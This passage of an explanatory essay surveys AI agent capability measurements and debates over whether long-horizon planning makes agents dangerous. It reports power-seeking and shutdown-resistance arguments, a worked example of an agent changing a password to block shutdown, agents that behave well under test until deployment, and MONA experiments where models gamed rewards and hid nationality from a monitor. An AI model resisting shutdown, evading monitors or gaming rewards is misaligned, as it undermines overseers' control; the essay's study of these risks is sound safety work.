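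The growth has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few were left that could show its upper limit. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts that model's horizon at about 4 hours at 80% reliability. Naam also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

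On November 20, 2026, METR published a new round of results from longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, Newsroom America reports, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

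ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

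### Paid projects and research tasks

Unlike most jobs, METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

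When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent therefore matched or beat the professional on about one project in six in July and about two in five in November, though a client would still have to find out which ones.

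For the index's July results, the Center for AI Safety paired newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and manages its loop. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffolding, and we can infer even less about the effect of planning.

OpenAI has published figures on work that its own researchers hand to agents. In September 2026, it noted that tasks of four to eight hours still needed a human to step in more than half the time, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the update from November, gives estimated rates of unaided success:

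| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Task length alone doesn't determine whether an agent needs help, because the kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

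The rise may overstate how much the agents have improved, for two reasons. First, OpenAI warned that some of it may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learn to stop giving an agent jobs that don't suit it, its success rate goes up even if the agent stays the same. Second, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

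Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. By Naam's calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. But Naam puts the horizon extrapolated from benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's figure, so that difference in speed leaves a good part of the gap unexplained. The most likely explanation for the rest is that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and found that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

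These figures measure work on tasks that people chose. The nearest thing to evidence about whether agents choose goals comes from interviews at OpenAI. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. An agent that suggests how to improve a model is helping with a goal that people set, though in research a good suggestion can easily become the next project.

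### How much freedom users give their agents

Benchmarks show what agents can do when nobody interferes. The best source on what people allow them to do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with models that customers use through the company's API.

In Claude Code, a user can approve actions one at a time or let the agent approve them all automatically. Anthropic reports that new users chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. On the five-level scale, that is a move from approver toward observer, although these users have more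 control than an observer who can't stop the agent.

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. If better models were the only cause, we would expect a jump at each release. Anthropic concluded that users were also granting more independence over time, and that its existing models could handle more than people let them do, a difference it called a "deployment overhang".

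Better performance also played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who build an agent are not typical users, and the average doesn't distinguish between rescuing the agent and approving its actions. Still, we would expect this pattern if people give more freedom to agents that perform better. If so, anything that makes an agent more reliable, including planning, can increase its freedom to act without approval, but only if a person decides to allow it.

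### Do these agents consult a world model?

Public documents do not show whether the leading language-model agents consult a separate world model before they act. METR describes the agents it tests as a model combined with a scaffold that provides tools and manages the interaction, with no mention of a separate predictor. But METR is describing its own test set-up, and an AI company could include other components in its products without announcing them. The growth in time horizons is therefore not proof that agents advance without a world model or because of one.

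Defenders of planning also have a good reply to the whole argument. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they act, and some of it looks like planning. Suppose a coding agent has to rename a column in a hospital's database. It might first reason that renaming the column at once would break the nightly stock report, while adding a new column and moving the data across would not, and then take the safer route. A single language model proposed both actions, predicted their results and chose the better one, so the agent planned without a separate world model.

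If that is what happens in general, training and planning are not competing explanations, because training may be how these agents learned to plan. METR's measurements offer some support. Lee gives o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 as its first "reasoning model", a horizon of 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. But o1 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and a lot besides reasoning changed in that time. Much of the increase also falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

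Reasoning before acting isn't always planning. An agent may reason to recall a fact, check a sum or work out what the user meant, without comparing possible futures. It may also write down a prediction that has no effect on what it does next. To test for an effect, researchers would have to change only the agent's predictions and see whether its actions change. Some have run tests of this kind on game-playing networks that may plan implicitly, and others have given language models a separate simulator to consult. Scores on METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index would look the same whether an agent had become better at looking ahead or had just learned to make fewer mistakes.

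## The view that planning far ahead is what makes an agent dangerous

Some researchers doubt that people could reliably stop a capable agent from acting without approval if it planned far enough ahead. Such an agent could predict that people might switch it off or overrule it, that it would then lose most of its future reward, and that it would score better by preventing them. On this view, the danger comes less from the world model than from a long horizon, meaning an objective that counts results far into the future.

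### Why different objectives favour the same steps

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early version of the argument, using a robot whose only objective is to play good chess. It has four steps:

1. The robot chooses the actions that it predicts will lead to the most good chess.
2. A robot that is off plays no chess, so plans in which it stays on score higher.
3. Extra time, energy and computing power would help it play better, so plans in which it gains resources score higher too.
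4. If somebody gave it a different objective, it would play less chess in future, so it also scores higher by keeping its present objective.

Staying on and gaining resources also help an agent that manages a stockroom or looks for new drugs. Researchers call these instrumental goals, because they are useful for reaching other goals, and call the claim that most objectives lead to them instrumental convergence. None of this requires the third kind of autonomy, choosing one's own goals. The trouble comes from the intermediate steps the agent adds, even if a person writes the objective.

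Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Careful design might therefore counteract them, but he doubted that simple barriers would work. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he imagines designers who give a system a revulsion to changing its own code. The system might then build a second program to do the work it cannot do itself.

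### A worked example with an off switch

Suppose the hospital's stockroom agent earns 1 point for each day of work, and the hospital plans to shut it down after three days. The agent can prevent the shutdown by changing the password on the account that controls it, but this takes a day, during which it earns nothing. The agent earns 3 points if it allows the shutdown, or H − 1 points if it prevents the shutdown and its objective covers H days.

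| Horizon H | Leave the switch alone | Prevent the shutdown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 2 | Leave it alone |
| 4 days | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 5 days | 3 | 4 | Prevent |
| 20 days | 3 | 19 | Prevent |

Preventing the shutdown gives the agent more points only when the horizon, H, is greater than 4 days. The hospital could deter the agent by deducting points for interfering with the switch, but the penalty has to grow with the horizon. At 20 days it must exceed 16 points, and at 365 days it must exceed 361.

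A long horizon can also make an unlikely attempt worthwhile. If changing the password has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the agent does better on average by trying when H is greater than 13. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) shows more generally that an agent with no built-in aversion to gaining power at people's expense will choose to confront them if it is sufficiently far-sighted. This holds for any fixed chance of shutdown and any finite penalty for confrontation.

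Many agents have a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon. Such an agent gains γ³/(1 − γ) − 1 points by preventing the shutdown, which is positive when γ is above about 0.68. With γ = 0.997, the value Dreamer 4 used in Minecraft, the penalty would have to exceed about 329 points to outweigh this gain.

The result depends on three assumptions. One is that the objective counts points the agent could earn after the planned shutdown. If it counts only the first three days, the agent earns 3 points by allowing the shutdown and 2 by preventing it. The hospital could instead keep the long horizon and credit the agent with 1 point for every day it is off. The agent would then earn H points by allowing the shutdown and H − 1 by preventing it. But the hospital would have to set this credit carefully, because at 2 points for each day off, the agent would do best by getting itself switched off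 early.

For the agent to interfere with the switch, its world model also has to include the switch. If the model predicts 20 days of work whatever the agent does, changing the password looks like a wasted day. A model trained on recordings in which nobody ever used the switch might make this mistake. The mistake would keep the agent from interfering, but only until somebody improved the model. LeCun wants agents to foresee events they can't undo, which for the agent include a permanent shutdown.

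Finally, the agent needs some action that prevents the shutdown. If it can only write stock orders, it can't change a password, so the hospital's decisions about tools and permissions matter here as much as the horizon does. But designers may overlook some of the available actions. For example, an agent that exchanges messages with the staff could try to persuade them to leave it running.

A model-free agent, which doesn't consult a world model before acting, could learn the same behaviour by trial and error if it went through many shutdowns in training and the training credited its early actions with later rewards. Removing the planner but keeping the long horizon would therefore not remove the incentive.

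### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The example uses one objective, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what happens across all possible objectives in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their environments have a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, which is one that collects as much reward as possible.

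The main argument rests on symmetry. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, "off" or one of three rooms, and stays there for good. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. "Off" has the highest reward in six of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. For each order in which "off" is best, swapping its reward with that of any room gives an order in which that room is best. With 999 rooms, "off" would be best in one order in a thousand.

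Turner and colleagues also define power mathematically, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state s, V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average runs over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for already being in s. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between staying put and moving for good to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

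The theorems give some support to the view that the horizon matters. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, such an agent is as likely to choose an action that leaves few options open as one that leaves many. When the agent maximizes average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, such an optimal agent would usually avoid the ghosts even if a random reward function replaced the game's scoring. Some of the results hold for every discount factor, but only in environments that meet symmetry conditions that are hard to satisfy.

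The theorems leave large gaps in the argument that planning far ahead makes an agent dangerous. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They also show that gaining power can be a detour that most reward functions do not justify. "Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally, but designers choose reward functions on purpose and would never use most of these. Turner and colleagues also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

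### A proposal to ban some long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article co-written by Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others, bases a policy proposal on the danger of long horizons. It defines a long-term planning agent as any algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward over a long period is a central example, whether or not it has a separate world model.

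Michael Cohen, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. Rewards reach an agent through some physical process, such as a person typing in a score. A capable agent will consider that it might get the highest reward by controlling that process. Once it had control, it could raise its expected reward further only by making interference less likely. The chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent would always have a use for more resources. Cohen's argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally when uncertain, can experiment with its own inputs without losing too much by doing so, and has a workable way to take control.

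Cohen and colleagues do not expect safety tests to reveal such behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent. Testers can't give the agent a real chance to escape control, because it might succeed, and an agent that recognizes a fake chance has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. Cohen adds that a test could work for years on weaker agents and then fail on the first agent that can tell it is a test.

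Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators identify these agents by their dangerous capabilities and by how much computation was used to train them. Regulators could exempt systems that only imitate people, which he does not expect to use their abilities for radically superhuman actions, and relax the ban once researchers know how to make long-term planners safe.

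Cohen concedes that some long-term planners would be harmless even though they meet the definition and would fall under the ban. He still argues for a ban on the grounds that nobody knows how to build a long-term planner that could escape human control but would decline to do so. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but regulators would need to decide how long a "long" horizon is before they could apply the definition.

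Language-model agents are hard to classify. In 2024, Cohen considered chatbots technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Since then, reinforcement learning has driven much of their progress in coding and mathematics, so the exemption for imitators now fits them less well. The length of the tasks they can finish is not enough to classify them either, because an agent could finish a day-long task even if its objective gave no weight to what happens afterward.

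### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

Training rarely produces an optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a similar result can hold for agents that aren't optimal. The result applies when changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. If an agent can bring about far more outcomes with power than without it, most settings will direct it toward an outcome that requires power.

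Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that learned policies tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on. That condition may not hold, because a trained agent may pursue something other than its reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value the keys as well, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. We can infer less about how such an agent will behave from a theorem about its reward function.

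Thorstad's main objection is that skill at planning does not determine what an agent is willing to do. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent with several goals may pass up a useful opportunity. Thorstad accepts the first claim but argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the third.

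As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognize a bad reading of its instructions, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would act. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model attacked a real software project even though it often judged such attacks harmful when asked about them separately.

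A defender of the long-horizon view can answer with the stockroom example. Suppose training makes the agent value leaving the off switch alone at 10 points. With a 10-day horizon it leaves the switch alone, because interfering gains only 6 points, but with a 20-day horizon it interferes, because that gains 16. Any value with a fixed weight will be outweighed by a large enough future reward. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank doesn't seem to work like this, because he wouldn't do it "even for great instrumental gain". The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether training can produce firm limits like his or only preferences that a longer horizon can outweigh. The power-seeking theorems don't settle this, because they start from a reward function and do not model how training shapes an agent's values.

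### What tests in 2026 found

If reinforcement learning generally pushed models toward instrumental goals, we would expect them to pursue such goals more often as training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The study gave 16 of these versions the same 76 prompts, which covered situations such as the model evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

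| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The share rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell to less than half its starting value. In preliminary results for a larger model in the same family, it also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The height of the peak is uncertain because a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version.

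These results are evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes a model seek power. They are less informative about long horizons, because this training rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, and the model gets no extra reward for continuing to run afterwards. Alparslan and colleagues also measured what the model wrote, and they caution that a positive score does not show that the model has a corresponding goal.

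*SysAdmin* (2026) tested actions instead, giving leading models access to a computer system and a set of administration tasks. A judge model flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks. The rate fell after a correction for the judge's errors, though 40 cases remained. The test readily detected power-seeking when models were explicitly told to pursue instrumental goals, so the rate probably isn't low because the test misses such behaviour.

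Other work, such as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), has found resistance to shutdown in particular circumstances. An unfinished task matches the first assumption in the stockroom example because the agent can still achieve something after the planned shutdown. The paper is among the sources for *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of an agent's work into shutdown tests.

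Low rates in today's tests may not carry over to more powerful agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which an administration task does not offer. None of these results isolates the effect of planning further ahead, which would require an experiment that changes only the planning horizon.

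### Shortening the horizon

Cohen's own suggestion, Boxed Myopic AI, puts the agent in a sealed room with a human user. The agent tries to maximize only the reward within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so nothing it causes outside the room can affect that reward. But such an agent can't interact with the outside world quickly or often, which rules out many commercial uses.

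Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that doesn't need a sealed room. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the immediate reward, r₀, plus the discounted later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score given at the time of the action:

r₀ + approval

An overseer, either a person or another AI model, must set the approval score before seeing the outcome, by predicting how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

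In the stockroom example, a day's work gives an immediate reward of 1 point, and changing the password gives 0. The points from later days no longer count. The agent would therefore learn to interfere only if the overseer's approval were more than 1 point higher for changing the password than for ordinary work.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a combination of steps that its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

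In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then poor code that passed them. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned a lower reward during training but wrote better code.

The second setting involved artificial loan applications. The model first had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor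 did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model did much worse, so it was relying on that information. The MONA model's results stayed about the same.

Both of these tasks had only two steps. To vary the horizon over a longer task, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one of two boxes can push both into the hole and score twice. With accurate approval scores, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With inaccurate approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even when the scores were very inaccurate, the agent succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

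This is direct evidence that a longer horizon can cause unwanted behaviour, because the environment and its flawed reward stayed the same. However, it comes from a toy case in which cheating was easy to find and earned twice as much reward, so it does not show how often a longer horizon would cause such behaviour in a realistic task.

The approval scores have to be independent of real outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried setting the scores by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The agent then learned to pass hidden information about nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. This matters for planning with world models because a designer might use an accurate simulator to calculate the approval scores. The researchers warn that doing so with the agent's own policy would bring back much the same incentives as ordinary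 reinforcement learning.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because the overseer would not have approved of it. In Go this would be purely a drawback, since the rules define winning exactly. But in a task with a flawed reward, a strategy that nobody understands may be either brilliant or a way of cheating, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

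MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and correcting bad behaviour takes fewer resources. They developed it for future agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

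Another remedy keeps the long planning horizon but removes the agent's preference for running longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to compare two futures only if both last equally long. A stockroom agent trained this way would prefer scoring 19 points in 20 days to scoring 10 in the same time, but would have no preference between running for 20 days and stopping after three. It would therefore have no reason to spend a day changing the password. In grid worlds, the trained agents did their tasks almost as well as possible and showed almost no tendency to lengthen or shorten their runs. If the method also works for capable agents, designers could remove this incentive to resist shutdown without giving up long-term planning.

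## The view that an explicit planner is easier to keep safe

Shortening an agent's horizon makes planning less useful. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others would rather use a planner's structure to keep it safe. An explicit planner chooses a plan before it acts, so people can first examine the plan, the world model and the objective, whereas a single trained policy gives them much less to examine.

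Suppose the hospital wants to be sure no ward runs out of insulin. If its stockroom agent is a single policy, the hospital can restrict the agent's orders, for instance by blocking any above 500 boxes. But whether a ward runs out depends on what happens after the order. If the agent is a planner, the staff can look at the stock levels it predicts for the next six weeks, reject any plan in which insulin falls below a set limit, and change that limit the same day without retraining anything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the outputs lead to.

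A world model may also be simpler than a good policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any policy that plays chess well, so people can check the rules more easily. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it is an empirical question whether this holds in other domains.

### Guardrail costs

LeCun's planner searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. In *World Models*, a lecture he gave at Brown University in April 2026, he splits this cost into two parts. A task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalize unsafe states at every step along the way:

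F = task cost(s[T]) + guardrail cost(s[1]) + … + guardrail cost(s[T])

Suppose the stockroom agent is comparing two plans, and the hospital's guardrail adds a penalty for each day the predicted insulin supply falls below three days' worth.

| Plan | Spending | Days below the limit | Total if the penalty is $40 a day | Total if the penalty is $500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 2 | $980 | $1,900 |
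| B | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the $500 penalty the agent chooses plan B, but with the $40 penalty it chooses plan A and lets the insulin run low. A guardrail cost prevents a violation only if it outweighs the benefit of breaking the limit. The hospital could instead have the planner discard every plan that breaks the limit.

LeCun (2024) wants AI systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good behaviour, but an unusual prompt can still get around that training. A planner calculates the guardrail costs of every plan it considers, however unusual the request. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun calls this "safe by construction" and compares it to aircraft safety.

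If the search works, the chosen plan is safe according to the agent's predictions. It is safe in reality only if the guardrail measures the right thing and the world model predicts the danger. If the model omits the fact that deliveries stop over the holidays, it may predict no low days for plan A, and the guardrail will add no penalty. LeCun (2023) suggests that a planner facing several possible futures can plan for the average case or the worst case. If plan A has only a one-in-twenty chance of causing the two low days, its average cost with the $500 penalty is $950, so an average-case planner picks it. A worst-case planner still picks plan B, but it too considers only the futures that its model includes.

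The guardrails also work only while the agent is planning. In LeCun's design, once a skill becomes a habit, a policy carries it out without planning. The policy learned from plans that satisfied the guardrails, but nothing checks whether its new actions do.

### Who can write the right cost?

LeCun's 2022 proposal puts the designers' fixed costs in a module that neither training nor outside interference can change. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes objects that nobody knows what to put in the module. LeCun's suggestions include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Byrnes argues that removing these three costs would not solve this problem, which is another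 case of instrumental convergence, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even an objective like designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to seek resources and control.

LeCun also suggests costs that would make the agent enjoy human company and dislike human pain. Byrnes works through one way to build them. People watch video from the robot and score each frame for things like whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the scores, and the designers freeze it inside the cost module. If the agent then strapped people into beds and kept them on a heroin drip, and they thanked it constantly, the network might give the scene nearly perfect scores. Byrnes considers some failure of this kind fairly likely, though not necessarily this one.

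The frozen network and the critic both have to evaluate situations unlike their training data, which is difficult. The frozen network has to score new scenes, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of untried plans. A planner makes this harder because it searches for the lowest estimated cost, and some of the lowest estimates will be errors. Freezing the cost module keeps it from drifting but also preserves its mistakes.

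*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply named after the hierarchical version of LeCun's design, suggests changes to meet these objections. It concedes that the design is not provably safe but points out that other practical approaches, such as training on human feedback, aren't either. The comparison is fair, but it falls well short of showing that the design is safe by construction. Byrnes agrees that a solution is possible in principle, since most human brains produce some concern for others, but thinks researchers should find it before they build the rest of the agent.

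Byrnes's objection is strongest for a general-purpose agent that has to care about human welfare. It is much weaker for a narrow job, where engineers can write and test a rule to keep three days of insulin in stock or to keep a robot arm a metre away from people.

### SafeDreamer: planning under a cost limit

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested such narrow costs in simulation. It extended Dreamer so that the world model predicts a safety cost, such as one for hitting an obstacle, as well as a reward. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost per episode under a limit.

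One version plans before every action:

1. The planner samples about 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs each one through the world model.
2. It adds up the predicted cost of each sequence and scales the total up to a whole episode.
3. If enough sequences are under the limit, it keeps only those and ranks them by predicted reward. If too few are, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.
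4. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones. After six rounds, the agent carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final set.

For the tasks with camera images, the limit was 2 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan passes only if its predicted costs add up to less than about 0.03, so one confidently predicted collision is enough to rule it out. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero because the learned model may predict a tiny cost even when the agent is safe, and then no plan would pass. Under step 3, the agent still acts when every plan breaks the limit, so the limit guides the search but does not guarantee that the agent stays within it.

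In five navigation tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model system that also limits penalties for unsafe behavior, and its penalties were 94.3% lower. Huang and colleagues also compared it with DreamerV3, which does not try to limit penalties, in two racing simulations. The penalties were for skidding in the first and for hitting barriers and fences in the second.

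| Simulation | System | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

Avoiding nearly all of the cost reduced the reward by less than 2% in the first simulation and by about 21% in the second.

However, the 94.3% figure and the racing results all come from a version of SafeDreamer that does background planning, so no planner checked its actions. These results are good evidence that an agent can learn caution from a world model, but they don't test this view's main claim, that checking a plan before acting makes an agent safer. The decision-time versions, which do plan before acting, also had almost no safety violations in the camera tasks. Neither kind of planning earned more reward on every task. A decision-time version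 did better among moving obstacles, while the background version learned to push a box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap, which the decision-time versions had trouble finding.

### What a latent state can leave out

Huang and colleagues also removed the part of training that teaches the world model to reconstruct what the agent observes. Without it, the cost did not fall. In a separate test, the cost fell more when the latent state was larger. Both results suggest that the agent avoids a hazard only if its latent state keeps enough information about that hazard.

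The experiment raises a concern about LeCun's world models, which predict only summaries. They are trained differently, so the experiment does not show that they would fail in the same way. But a guardrail cost calculated from a summary can't reflect a danger that the summary omits.

Wang and colleagues warn that a latent state may compress information about hazards, merge it with other information or make it hard to audit. The risk is greatest in models that learn only what they need for the task, as MuZero does. A stockroom agent that learned to predict spending might not distinguish a working fridge from a broken one until the insulin had spoiled. Zou (2026) adds in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety claim depends are often missing from the model.

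Engineers can therefore locate the predictions when the world model is separate from the policy, but they still need a way to interpret them. They can train another network to translate the latent state into a readable form, but then they have to check that network too. They can also leave the agent's planning unrestricted and check its plans with a second world model that people can understand.

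### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues take this second route. Their 17 authors include Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Omohundro. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components besides the agent:

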